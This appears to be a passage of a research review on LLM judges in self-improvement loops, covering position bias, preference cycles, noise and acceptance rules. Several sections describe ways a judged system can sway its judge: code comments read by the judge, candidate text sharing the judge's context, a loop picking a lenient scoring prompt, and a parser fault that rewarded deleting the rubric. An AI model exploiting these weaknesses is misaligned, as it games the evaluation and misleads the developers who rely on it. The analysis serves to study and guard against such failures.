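Neither gain is conclusive. Even if the final judge kept every earlier match, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.25 for the gain of three over the baseline and 0.06 for the gain of five over round five. A p-value here is the chance of a change at least that lopsided, in either direction, if the order made no difference. The lower average error is somewhat better evidence, since it was between 0.65 and 0.72 in each of the first five rounds, but Wahi ran each round only once.

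Another weakness is that senior engineers scored only 15 of the repositories. A model tuned to match them scored the other 39, so the results mostly measure agreement with another model. Wahi acknowledges this and says the most valuable follow-up would be to replicate the study with other model families. He is also reporting on his own system, which outsiders cannot test because it runs on private infrastructure.

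Putting the reason before the score does not remove every effect of the prompt's format. In Xu and colleagues' test of score options, the judges wrote feedback before each score, but most still favoured options at certain positions in the list.

### Why a fixed prompt still matters

A loop that never changes its judge's prompt avoids contradictions between wordings, but its results still depend on what the judge favours under that one wording. In the model from the first section, each wording has its own judge quirks h, so the loop selects for q + h under that wording. Unlike random errors, which tend to cancel over many turns, these quirks persist because they bias the judge toward the same kind of change every time.

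Suppose an edit makes answers longer and raises their true quality by 0.2 in log-odds. The developers could ask the judge for the "more helpful" answer or the "better" one, and they consider the two requests equivalent. If the judge adds 0.5 for the extra length when asked for "more helpful" and subtracts 0.5 when asked for "better", the edit wins 67 percent of comparisons with the first wording and 43 percent with the second, with position and cyclic effects set to zero. Two loops that differ only in this phrase could drift towards answers of different lengths. This example follows from the model, and none of the paraphrasing studies above ran a loop to measure such drift.

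Comparing the judge's verdicts under each wording with human ratings may not show which wording to use. Subasic and colleagues had human ratings for three datasets, and on these the default wording's correlation with the ratings was within 0.02 of the best wording's. Two wordings can therefore match human ratings about equally well overall but disagree about individual texts, which matters in a hill-climbing loop because the loop acts on individual verdicts.

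Even with a fixed template, the prompt changes with each new challenger, because the candidates are part of it. As Padolsey points out, a model processes the text it is judging in the same context as its instructions, so that text can affect how the model applies them. This effect adds to h if it helps the challenger against every rival, and to c if it helps only against some.

The proposer can influence the judge more directly when the judge reads code, as in SIFT, than when it reads only outputs, because comments in the code reach the judge unchanged. Wahi found that his code judge gave too much credit for descriptive comments and tidy naming. When the judge reads only outputs, a new prompt can affect the verdict only through the answers it produces.

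The software around the judge can matter as well. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent harness, a program that lets a model work as an agent. The harness submitted items in batches of fifty. With identical instructions, the judge's agreement with itself on summary ratings fell from 99.8 percent with direct calls to 68.4 percent in the harness. Developers who test a judge through direct calls may overestimate how stable it will be inside their loop.

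### When the loop can edit the judge's prompt

A loop that can also change the judge's instructions can return to a version it has left, even when every wording gives transitive verdicts. Suppose one wording ranks A above B and another ranks B above A. A loop that holds B moves to A under the first wording, adopts the second wording, and then moves back to B. The earlier proof that a loop cannot return assumes the same judge makes every comparison.

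The loop also needs a way to decide which judge prompt is better. It cannot rely on rising scores, because a more lenient prompt raises them without any change to the system. Padolsey found that the same text received an average sexism score of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, but 3.17 on an equivalent scale from A to E. A loop that could choose the scale could make the text look less sexist without editing it.

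Reference labels give the loop an outside target, but a prompt can easily overfit a small set of them. Wahi tuned a judge prompt on 15 repositories until it matched 80 percent of the reference scores, but it matched only 51.9 percent on the full set of 54. If the 54 included the original 15 and their results did not change, the prompt matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41 percent. Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting. However, 15 repositories also had human scores, and if they were the same ones used for tuning, some of the gap could come from the switch to scores produced by a model.

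Even a larger set of labels would not protect a loop from faults in the software that reads the judge's answers. In an early version of Wahi's loop, an edit that deleted the scoring rubric won because the software replaced the judge's unreadable answers with a default score of 3, which happened to be closer to the human average.

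## When does a judge prefer A to B, B to C and C to A?

Preference cycles come mainly from chance, position bias and conflicts between criteria. They seem to be much rarer than order-dependent verdicts. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over both presentation orders and found cycles on at most 3 percent of instructions, most often when the three candidates were close in quality. Some published rates are far higher, but they also include inconsistencies other than three-way cycles.

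### Where cycles come from

When three candidates are equally strong, every verdict is a coin toss and chance alone produces a cycle in 25 percent of triples. The rate falls as the candidates move apart. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds, with A stronger than B and B stronger than C by 0.5 each in log-odds. A cycle can run in either direction, so its probability is

0.62 × 0.62 × 0.27 + 0.38 × 0.38 × 0.73 = 0.21

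where the first product is the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the second is the chance that all three verdicts go the other way. With gaps of 2.0 instead of 0.5, the probability drops to 3 percent.

Position bias can produce a cycle without any randomness. If a judge always picks the first candidate, its verdicts form a cycle when developers show it A before B, B before C and C before A. If they reverse only the last pair, the same judge ranks the candidates A, B, C. When the order of each pair is random, 2 of the 8 combinations of orders lead to a cycle, so the rate is again 25 percent.

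Conflicts between criteria can produce cycles even if the judge is noise-free and ignores position. Suppose it scores three candidates as follows and, in each pair, prefers the one that wins on more criteria.

| Candidate | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

B beats A on completeness and clarity, C beats B on accuracy and clarity, and A beats C on accuracy and completeness. Voting theorists call this pattern the Condorcet paradox, with voters in place of criteria. The total scores are equal here, but they don't have to be. Raising A's accuracy from 3 to 30 wouldn't change any verdict, because this judge ignores the size of each win. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the same pattern with rigour, vividness and richness as the criteria, and expect it when answers differ strongly in style.

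Combining results across test questions can produce a cycle, just as combining criteria can, even when the judge's ranking on each question is transitive. Suppose a loop that edits prompts keeps whichever version wins on more of three sampled questions. The judge ranks the versions' answers A, B, C on the first question, B, C, A on the second and C, A, B on the third. A then beats B on two questions, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

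Yu and colleagues also suggest that cycles arise when differences are too small for the judge to notice, much as people struggle to tell similar shades of orange apart. On its own, such a threshold only creates ties, so that A ties with B and B ties with C, although A clearly beats C. But if the judge must pick a winner and guesses on both ties, a quarter of the time it will pick B over A and C over B, which completes a cycle.

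Pointwise judges can also produce cycles if their scores vary between runs. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* notes this for comparisons based on how often a random score for one candidate exceeds a random score for the other. For example, suppose A's score is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's to be 1, 6 or 8, and C's to be 3, 5 or 7. Then A outscores B, B outscores C, and C outscores A, each in 5 of the 9 possible combinations. All three average 5, so a loop that compared averages would result in a tie.

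### How researchers measure intransitivity

Checking every triple is enough to detect any cycle, as long as the judge names a winner for each pair. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this step shortens any longer cycle to three candidates. *Who can we trust?* therefore measures a judge's cycle rate as the number of three-way cycles divided by the number of triples. It also cites TrustJudge, a 2025 method that looks for cycles among three or more candidates and combines the judge's probabilities to reduce such cycles.

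Xu and colleagues use two measures, both based on the probability that the judge prefers one response to another. They take this probability from the model's output probabilities instead of sampling a verdict.

Their percentage of non-transitive cases is the share of instructions on which the verdicts about three responses fit no ranking. They treat an average probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. The three pairs of responses have 27 possible combinations of wins, losses and ties, and 14 of these fit no ranking. Only 2 of the 14 are cycles. The other 12 involve ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C.

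The second measure, soft non-transitivity deviation, is how far the judge's preference probabilities depart from a single scale. For each of the three pairs, it takes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the actual probability and the one a single scale would predict from the other two pairs, then averages the results. The divergence is 0 when the two probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. The deviation can be positive without a cycle. If a judge prefers A to B 73 percent of the time and B to C 73 percent of the time, a single scale predicts that it will prefer A to C 88 percent of the time. If it does so only 60 percent of the time, it departs from the scale but still ranks A first.

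Position bias also raises this second measure, because the formula as printed computes the divergence before averaging over the two orders. If A comes before B, B before C and A before C, a constant position term b makes every predicted log-odds differ from the actual one by b, even if the judge's preferences otherwise fit a single scale.

### What Xu and colleagues found

Xu and colleagues used 20 models' responses to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the responses at temperature 0, twice in each order. Both judges are several generations old, so their rates may not hold for current models.

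The table shows the percentage of non-transitive cases for four trios of models, with each model's win rate on the AlpacaEval leaderboard in brackets. "Without band" means that any probability above 0.5 counts as a win, so almost all the remaining non-transitive cases are outright cycles.

| Trio | GPT-4-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-4-Turbo, without band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without band |
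|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (51.3), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5), Mistral-7B (14.7) | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o (51.3), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6) | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
| Yi-34B (29.7), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5), Mistral-7B (14.7) | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
| Qwen1.5-72B (26.5), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6), GPT-4-0314 (22.1) | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of transitivity violations is close to a coin-flipping judge's 25 percent with the tie band but never exceeds 2 percent without it, so nearly all of its violations involve ties.

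The model of the verdict from the first section shows how a tie band can create such violations even when the judge's underlying preferences are transitive. Suppose A lies 1.0 above B and B lies 1.0 above C in log-odds, with no cyclic preferences, and the position term is 4.0. Averaged over both orders, A beats B with probability 0.52 and B beats C with the same probability, so both pairs count as ties. A beats C with probability 0.56, which counts as a win, so the measure records a violation.

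Xu and colleagues give a similar explanation. At least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts depended on the order of the answers for over 96 percent of instructions, and averaging its preference probabilities over the two orders moved many of them close to 0.5. They suggest the small remaining preferences reflect other fixed biases, such as a bias towards longer answers. In the model, these biases are judge quirks, which fit on a single scale and so cannot cause cycles.

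GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were cyclic more often when the candidates were more similar. Without the tie band, cycles rose from 2 of 805 instructions for the most widely spaced trio to 23 for the closest, and soft deviation rose from 0.112 to 0.143. When Xu and colleagues examined all triples of the 20 models, both measures peaked where the gaps in win rate were near zero. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed no such pattern, and its soft deviation stayed between 0.259 and 0.265 for all four trios. These values may reflect position bias more than cyclic preferences, since position bias directly raises soft deviation.

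### Do cycles remain without position bias?

For the closest trio, Xu and colleagues found 217 instructions on which the order of the answers changed none of GPT-4-Turbo's three verdicts. Only one of these instructions produced a cycle. Of the other 588, 22 produced a cycle without the tie band, and 67 were non-transitive with it. They conclude that position bias contributes to intransitivity but is not its only cause, and they suspect that the judge weighs several criteria at once.

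A single surviving case is weak evidence for that conclusion. The difference between the two groups is also hard to interpret. Verdicts depend on order most often when candidates are close, and close candidates produce more cycles anyway, so closeness alone could explain some of the 22.

For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging over both orders lowered the number of non-transitive cases by 17 to 44 percent compared with showing each pair in one random order. The reduction was smallest for the closest trio. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the number rose slightly because averaging created so many near-ties.

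### Reasoning, checklists and ties

Xu and colleagues tried six prompts with GPT-4-Turbo on the closest trio. Some required reasoning before the verdict, some included a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the instruction, and some allowed a tie. The counts in the table are out of 805 instructions.

| Judge's prompt | No verdict depends on order | Non-transitive, with tie band | Non-transitive, without band |
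|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Reasoning | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning and checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Reasoning, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Reasoning and checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

Reasoning made the verdicts less dependent on order but doubled the number of cycles. One possible reason is that reasoning makes each verdict more extreme. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, GPT-4o's pairwise judgments on MT-Bench had an average standard deviation of 0.114 without reasoning and 0.012 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

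Suppose a judge without reasoning prefers A with a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.25 when A comes second. The average is 0.60, so A clearly wins. If reasoning pushes these probabilities to 1 and 0, the average becomes 0.50, and the pair either counts as a tie or has its winner decided by a tiny fluctuation. This would increase the number of violations without giving the judge any new cyclic preferences, but neither paper tests this explanation.

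Transitivity is a poor substitute for accuracy when developers choose a judge's prompt, because a judge that contradicts itself more may still be more accurate. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, reasoning raised GPT-4o's agreement with unanimous human verdicts on MT-Bench from 85.9 to 87.3 percent when the researchers averaged its probabilities over both orders. On RewardBench, another collection of human-labelled pairs, reasoning lowered its accuracy from 90.5 to 88.6 percent. The three smaller judges were generally more accurate with reasoning.

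Whether letting the judge declare ties helps depends on how researchers count non-transitive cases. Compared with reasoning alone, allowing ties reduced these cases from 153 to 144 with the tie band, but increased them from 47 to 92 without the band. If a declared tie is scored as exactly 0.5, it remains a tie even without the band, so many of the 92 cases may be inconsistent ties rather than cycles. The checklist barely helped on its own, and combining it with reasoning gave more violations than reasoning alone.

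### Why averaging over many instructions hides cycles

GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles on individual instructions, but Xu and colleagues found no outright cycle when they averaged its preferences over all instructions for every pair of the 20 models. They did find one when they used a single call in a random order for each comparison: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

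The averaged results still did not fit a single scale exactly. GPT-4-Turbo's responses won 50 percent of the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68 percent of the time against Claude 3 Opus's. On a single scale, GPT-4-Turbo would also win 68 percent of the time against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72 percent. Such deviations were large enough to change rankings. The researchers ranked the models 20 times, each time against a different fixed opponent. On average, two of these rankings placed only 61 percent of models in the same position.

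This reassurance applies to averages over hundreds of instructions. It is weaker for a loop that samples only a few questions per turn, such as the three in the plain prompt loop.

### Two measures with higher numbers

Yu and colleagues report a non-transitivity rate of 68 percent for Qwen2.5-Max. This is the share of answers that belong to a non-transitive group, not the share of triples that form cycles. To find these groups, they gave the judge seven answers to each AlpacaEval question, had it compare every pair in both orders, and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. A group is non-transitive if it has at least three answers, a chain of wins or ties leads from each answer to every other, and at least one pair is not tied.

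One unexpected verdict can put every answer in a non-transitive group. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers perfectly, except that the worst beats the best. All seven then belong to one group, so the rate is 100 percent, although only 5 of the 35 triples are cycles. If a single coin toss decided each pair, the expected rate would be 96 percent. A judge that always picked the answer shown first would score 0, because every pair would count as a tie.

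The measure is more useful for comparing judges under the same conditions. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, scored 82 percent, and Auto-J-13B, a model trained specifically for judging, scored 57 percent. Allowing ties raised Qwen2.5-Max's average to 77 percent, which is unsurprising because the measure includes inconsistent ties. Yu and colleagues also calculate a structural entropy, which is lower when the verdicts are closer to one clear ranking. It was 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Max and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-7B. They suspect that poor training data makes judges less transitive, and they test whether removing contradictory verdicts from that data helps.

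*Who can we trust?* reports another high figure, an average cycle rate of 0.44 when eight judges compared how engaging six chatbot replies were. If each pair had one winner, at most 8 of the 20 triples could be cyclic, a rate of 0.40. The reported rate is probably above this limit because the paper counts cycles in both directions and uses verdicts from both orders. A judge with a strong position bias can then pick A over B in one order and B over A in the other, so one triple may contain two cycles.

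The same paper fits a reliability value to each judge from the comparisons alone. Judges with fewer cycles received higher values, with correlations of 0.90 on news summaries and 0.93 on chatbot replies. These correlations partly follow from the method, because contradictory verdicts fit the underlying Bradley-Terry model badly. As a more independent check, judges with higher reliability values also ranked the texts more like humans did, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.67. But all eight judges were open-weight models with at most 9 billion parameters, and one was close to useless on some criteria, which can inflate a correlation across so few judges.

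### Telling a chance cycle from a stable one

A cycle in a single set of verdicts may be due to chance, so developers need to repeat the three comparisons. They should show each pair equally often in both orders, so that position bias is not mistaken for a cyclic preference. If the cycle was due to chance, the win rates will eventually fit a ranking or approach 50 percent. If it is stable, A will keep beating B, B will keep beating C, and C will keep beating A, each more than half the time.

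The direction of the cycles provides a further test. If L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A, with position effects removed, then

Pr(cycle A → B → C → A) / Pr(cycle in the other direction) = e^(L₁ + L₂ + L₃)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the three log-odds sum to zero, so chance cycles are equally likely in both directions. The invented judge from the first section has log-odds of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4, which sum to 2.4, and it produces a cycle in one direction 32 percent of the time and in the other 3 percent. A strong imbalance over many repeats indicates a cyclic preference, but it doesn't prove that the three favourites form a cycle. A judge with log-odds of 2.0, 2.0 and −1.0 also produces an imbalance, yet it favours A over B, B over C and A over C.

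The number of repeats needed to confirm a cycle depends on how decisive the judge is. If A wins nine of ten comparisons with B, chance is an unlikely explanation (two-sided p = 0.02). If A's true win rate is only 60 percent, it takes about 100 repeats to distinguish it from 50 percent. A cycle requires a real preference in all three pairs, so confirming a weak one takes about 300 verdicts. These should be separate from the verdicts that first revealed the cycle, because developers who search many triples will find some cycles by chance.

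Repeating a comparison does not help when the judge always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Its verdicts on close pairs may be arbitrary but fixed, so it can produce as many cycles as a judge that chooses at random, and each cycle will recur. Xu and colleagues used output probabilities, so the cycles in their data did not come from sampling individual verdicts, although small fluctuations in the model's output may have decided cases with probabilities near 0.5.

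### Why loops are exposed to cycles

A hill-climbing loop usually compares versions that differ by one edit. Both the model and GPT-4-Turbo's results suggest that cycles are most frequent among such close candidates. Successive versions may be even closer than the closest three models in AlpacaEval, which came from three different developers. Sampling only one verdict per comparison also adds chance cycles to any stable ones. However, the rise in cycles among close candidates was measured with only one old judge, and none of these studies measured cycles among successive versions in a loop.

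Small edits can also create the conflict between criteria. In the example above, moving from A to B reduces accuracy but improves completeness and clarity, moving from B to C reduces completeness but improves accuracy and clarity, and moving from C to A reduces clarity but improves accuracy and completeness. A judge that counts the criteria won sees each edit as an improvement, even though the three edits together lead back to A.

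## When do inconsistent verdicts make a loop wander?

A hill-climbing loop wanders when it accepts or rejects challengers based on something other than true quality. If the judge favours one position and the loop always shows the challenger in the same position, the loop accepts either nearly every small edit or almost none, and comparing the versions on more questions makes this worse. Random error is less dangerous because it shrinks with more questions, but it can still lower true quality if most proposed edits are harmful and the judge can barely tell good edits from bad ones. In the experiments so far, random error has most consistently made loops overstate their gains.

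### Acceptance under a fixed order

In the earlier example, two candidates are 0.4 apart in log-odds and the judge has a position term b of 1.0. If the challenger is the worse candidate, it wins 65 percent of single comparisons when it comes first, 20 percent when it comes second, and 42 percent when the order is random.

A loop may compare two versions on many questions and accept the challenger if it wins most of them. The table shows how often the loop would accept this harmful challenger, and how often it would accept a helpful one that is better by 0.4. These rates apply if the gap is the same on every question, verdicts are independent, and the loop keeps the incumbent in a tie.

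| Challenger's position | Harmful, 1 question | Harmful, 25 | Harmful, 100 | Helpful, 1 question | Helpful, 25 | Helpful, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always first | 65% | 93% | 99.8% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Always second | 20% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 35% | 7% | 0.1% |
| Random for each question | 42% | 21% | 5% | 58% | 79% | 93% |

Asking more questions helps the loop tell the helpful edit from the harmful one if the order is random. (The 5 percent would be 6 percent if a coin toss settled ties.) If the order is fixed, more questions only make the version in the favoured position more certain to win. A loop that always shows the challenger first accepts even the harmful edit almost every time, and one that always shows it second rejects even the helpful edit.

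Over many questions, a loop that shows the challenger first accepts it whenever its gap is above −b, while a loop that shows the challenger second accepts it only when its gap is above b. Most small edits probably fall between these two thresholds, so the first loop accepts nearly every edit and the second accepts almost none. Randomizing the order moves the threshold to zero, which is the correct value.

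The same fixed order can cause either failure, depending on the task. GPT-5.4-mini favoured one position when reading excerpts and the other when reading essays, so a loop that always showed it the challenger first might accept too many challengers on one task and stop accepting them on the other.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compares the effect of presentation order with the gains researchers usually report. Four judges compared each of 12 systems with GPT-4o-mini on 24 questions, in both orders. Appearing in slot A of the prompt gave a system an average advantage of 8.6 percentage points, while the median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points. Balancing the order removes this advantage, but some other errors remain however many questions are added. With one judge and balanced orders, the smallest difference the design could reliably detect fell from 19.1 points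 with 30 questions to 10.1 with 500, but only to 9.8 with 805.

Developers sometimes leave the order of candidates fixed. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a visual puzzle solver in which a judge reads several candidate solutions. The judge runs three times with the candidates in the same order, which the paper lists as a known limitation. However, the system chooses between puzzle answers rather than successive versions of an agent.

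### How random error can lead a loop downhill

Even a judge with no position bias sees only a sample of questions, so luck affects which version wins. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this for loops that score each version on a finite set of questions. In their model, a challenger's measured gain is the sum of three parts:

- its true effect, which varies between challengers around an average μ with standard deviation s
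- an error that all challengers in the same turn share, because they face the same incumbent on the same questions
- an error specific to that challenger.

If the loop keeps the challenger with the highest measured gain, it tends to pick one with a lucky error. Its measured gain therefore overstates its true gain, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Let e be the standard deviation of the challenger-specific error, and let σ² = s² + e² and h² = s²/σ². On fresh questions, the average overstatement is

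(1 − h²) σ κ

where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, one per challenger. It is about 1.03 for four challengers and 1.77 for sixteen. For example, if s is 1 point and e is 5.6 points, the best-looking of four challengers has a measured gain that is 5.7 points too high on average. Its true effect is only 0.2 points better than the average of the four.

Hu and Tang also derive a case in which the loop gets steadily worse. Suppose every challenger lowers true accuracy by the same amount, and the loop draws fresh questions each turn. Sometimes a challenger scores higher by luck, and the loop accepts it, recording a gain each time even though true accuracy has fallen.

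Suppose the loop proposes one challenger per turn, and each is truly 1 point less accurate than the current version. Suppose also that exactly one of the two versions is right on about one question in ten, so the variance of the score difference on a single question is about 0.1. With 16 questions, the standard error of the measured gain is √(0.1/16), or 7.9 points, and the loop accepts 45 percent of challengers. After 20 turns it has lost about 9 points of true accuracy, although the measured gain averaged 6 points per accepted change. With 256 questions, the standard error falls to 2.0 points and the loop accepts 31 percent of challengers, so it still loses about 6 points in 20 turns.

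These figures use a normal approximation, which ignores ties. If each answer is either right or wrong, two such versions tie on 16 questions about a third of the time. A loop that keeps the incumbent in a tie would then accept 28 percent of the harmful challengers with 16 questions and 27 percent with 256. The larger set would therefore hardly reduce the drift, though it would still make each reported gain more realistic. Proposing more challengers per turn makes the loop more likely to accept a harmful one. In the normal approximation with 16 questions and half the error variance shared, a loop that picks the best of four harmful challengers accepts it in about three-quarters of turns.

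Whether noise makes a loop decline depends on the edits the proposer offers. Suppose the true effects still average −1 point but vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. Helpful challengers now win more often than harmful ones, and the single-challenger loop roughly breaks even with 16 questions and gains about 0.6 points per turn with 256. The risk of decline is greatest when most edits are harmful and their effects differ by less than the noise.

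The same reasoning applies to a pairwise LLM judge. A slightly worse challenger that wins 49 percent of randomly ordered verdicts still wins a majority of 101 independent verdicts 42 percent of the time and a majority of 1,001 verdicts 26 percent of the time.

### What noise did in real loops

Hu and Tang tested their model on loops that rewrite a language model's instructions. Their evaluator was a finite set of questions with known answers, not an LLM judge. It had no position bias, cyclic preferences or other judge quirks, so the results show the effect of noise alone.

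In the main experiments, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters both performed the task and proposed rewrites of its instruction. The tasks were to sort questions into 50 types (TREC), sort bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each loop began with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each turn, the proposer read four of the model's mistakes and wrote four new instructions. The loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on the selection questions, a rule known as greedy acceptance. The researchers then measured true quality on 600 held-out questions.

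In one set of runs, every proposal, including rejected ones, was scored on the held-out questions. The first rewrite often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task, and on average rewrites lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Stronger proposers, including a 14-billion-parameter model, did little better. If proposals in other loops are similar, a fixed order that makes the judge accept nearly everything would hurt performance.

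The researchers also ran a pre-registered study, with the hypotheses and design fixed in advance. They ran each configuration eight times with different random seeds. The table shows the results for greedy acceptance. The first number in each cell is the held-out gain over the starting instruction, and the second is the loop's final score on its selection questions minus its held-out accuracy. Both are in points.

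| Model and task | 16 selection questions | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 / 17.3 | 18.5 / 8.0 | 24.2 / 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 / 16.6 | 19.8 / 5.4 | 20.4 / 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 / 13.2 | 0.0 / 5.3 | −0.5 / 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 / 19.6 | −1.1 / 12.2 | 3.1 / 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. More questions also led to larger real gains on TREC, but the increase on GSM8K was small enough to be chance. On Banking77, the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points with 16 questions, while their held-out accuracy barely changed.

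The loops still accepted harmful edits when they used larger question sets. With 16 questions, 19 of 69 accepted edits across the four settings lowered held-out accuracy, compared with 49 of 150 with 256 questions. But the share of accepted edits that seriously lowered accuracy, by at least 1.8 points (about the standard error of the held-out measurement), fell from 19 to 11 percent.

None of these loops declined much, partly because a one-sentence instruction is easy to improve. Hu and Tang therefore restarted a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from an instruction that an earlier loop had already improved. With 16 selection questions, the average reported gain on TREC was 14.8 points, but held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 points (standard error 2.7). On Banking77, the reported gain was 11.7 points and the real gain was 0.2. This is mild wandering, since the loop kept accepting changes with no clear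 improvement in held-out accuracy. With 256 questions, the real gains were 4.6 points on TREC and 2.0 on Banking77.

Two established prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2, also overstated their progress on small validation sets. With 16 validation questions and a budget of 2,250 evaluations, GEPA's measured gain on TREC was 45.0 points, but the real gain was 18.5. Scoring the first and latest instructions on separate questions corrects the reported gain but not the loop itself. When Hu and Tang did this with 64 questions not used for selection, the average bias disappeared, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

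### Why reusing questions may protect the incumbent

The downhill result assumes fresh questions each turn, but most loops reuse the same set. An incumbent that won partly by luck then keeps its inflated score, which later challengers have to beat. Suppose an incumbent's true accuracy is 65 percent but it scored 75 percent on the selection questions. A challenger with a true accuracy of 70 percent is better, but it will usually lose unless those questions happen to favor it too. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, and it could block real improvements as well as harmful changes.

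Their data fit this account but do not prove it. In the later turns of the pre-registered loops, luck inflated the incumbent's score by an average of 13.6 points with 16 questions and 1.7 with 256. When the incumbent had won on the same 16 questions, the measured gains of accepted changes were 5.2 points too high, whereas the fresh-question model gives 9.7. In one small exploratory comparison on TREC, loops that drew 64 fresh questions each turn accepted 33 changes over three runs, compared with 16 when the questions stayed the same, but ended with a smaller gain (14.4 points against 21.3). The fresh-question loops also had fewer valid proposals to choose from.

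*Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) offers a mathematical parallel. It studies a simple hill-climber that edits a string of n zeros and ones to maximise the number of ones before the first zero. With some probability, noise changes the string just before scoring. If the climber rescores its current string for every comparison, it can find the best string in a reasonable time only when this probability is at most of order (log n)/n². If it keeps the current string's first score, it can still do so when the probability stays constant as n grows. With one-bit edits and noise in half of all evaluations, the paper's upper bound on the expected search time is about six times the bound without noise.

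If an incumbent keeps a score that was high by luck, a new candidate whose true quality matches that score can still overtake it. If the incumbent is scored again each turn, a good one can be replaced whenever it gets an unlucky score. A loop that edits prompts may be unable to overcome an inflated score, since its proposer may never produce a version good enough to match it.

Neither study tested a pairwise judge, which compares the incumbent with each challenger directly instead of reusing a stored score. If its verdicts are random, every comparison adds new noise, so the loop may behave more like the fresh-question case than like the loops in these experiments. When a loop keeps the incumbent's answers from turn to turn, as the plain prompt loop does, the incumbent still benefits from lucky answers, but a lucky verdict doesn't carry over to the next comparison.

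### Does a stricter rule prevent the drift?

If most proposals are harmful, a loop should require more than a positive measured gain before accepting one. Hu and Tang show that when challengers' errors are independent, the best threshold for a single turn is −μe²/s², where e now covers all the error in a measured gain. In their pilot runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on TREC, μ was −9.4 points and s was 7.1 points for later rewrites. With a variance of 0.1 per question, the threshold would be about 12 points with 16 questions and 0.7 points with 256.

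Stricter acceptance rules helped when the researchers tested single decisions on fresh questions. With 16 questions, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, as expected from the downhill result. A rule that used the pilot data to estimate each challenger's true effect did 0.77 points better per decision, mainly because it accepted changes in 8 percent of decisions instead of 44 percent. More than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful.

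The advantage disappeared in complete runs with reused questions. With 16 questions, the pilot-based rule finished an average of 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (95 percent interval from 4.3 below to 0.1 above). Another rule, which chose a challenger on half of the questions and required it to win on the other half too, finished 1.6 points below. On TREC, a conventional significance test finished 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 below with the larger one. It accepted only three changes in 16 runs, so it missed most of the large early gains.

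*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for loops that edit an agent's written instructions for using tools and making decisions. Its rule for accepting an edit compares the agent's answers before and after the edit, question by question. The rule can count a newly wrong answer more heavily than a newly correct one, limits how many correct answers an edit may turn wrong, and requires a significant advantage. Loops using this rule ended with higher scores than loops that kept any edit with a higher score in all 20 combinations of four models and five benchmarks, by 8.7 points on average.

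A version without the significance test achieved 6.2 of those points. Comparing question by question cannot by itself explain this gain, because having more wins than losses is the same as having a higher total score, so the gain must come from the extra protection for answers that were already correct, or from chance. Wang and colleagues also tuned their rule's settings on held-out data, and their results tables give no margins of error. The two studies therefore differ in too many ways to show which feature of an acceptance rule matters most.

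### The case that greedy acceptance does real damage

The strongest warning about greedy acceptance comes from *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), which used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. A separate model proposed one prompt edit per round. The loop selected edits using the same 40 questions each round, and another 120 questions served as an independent check.

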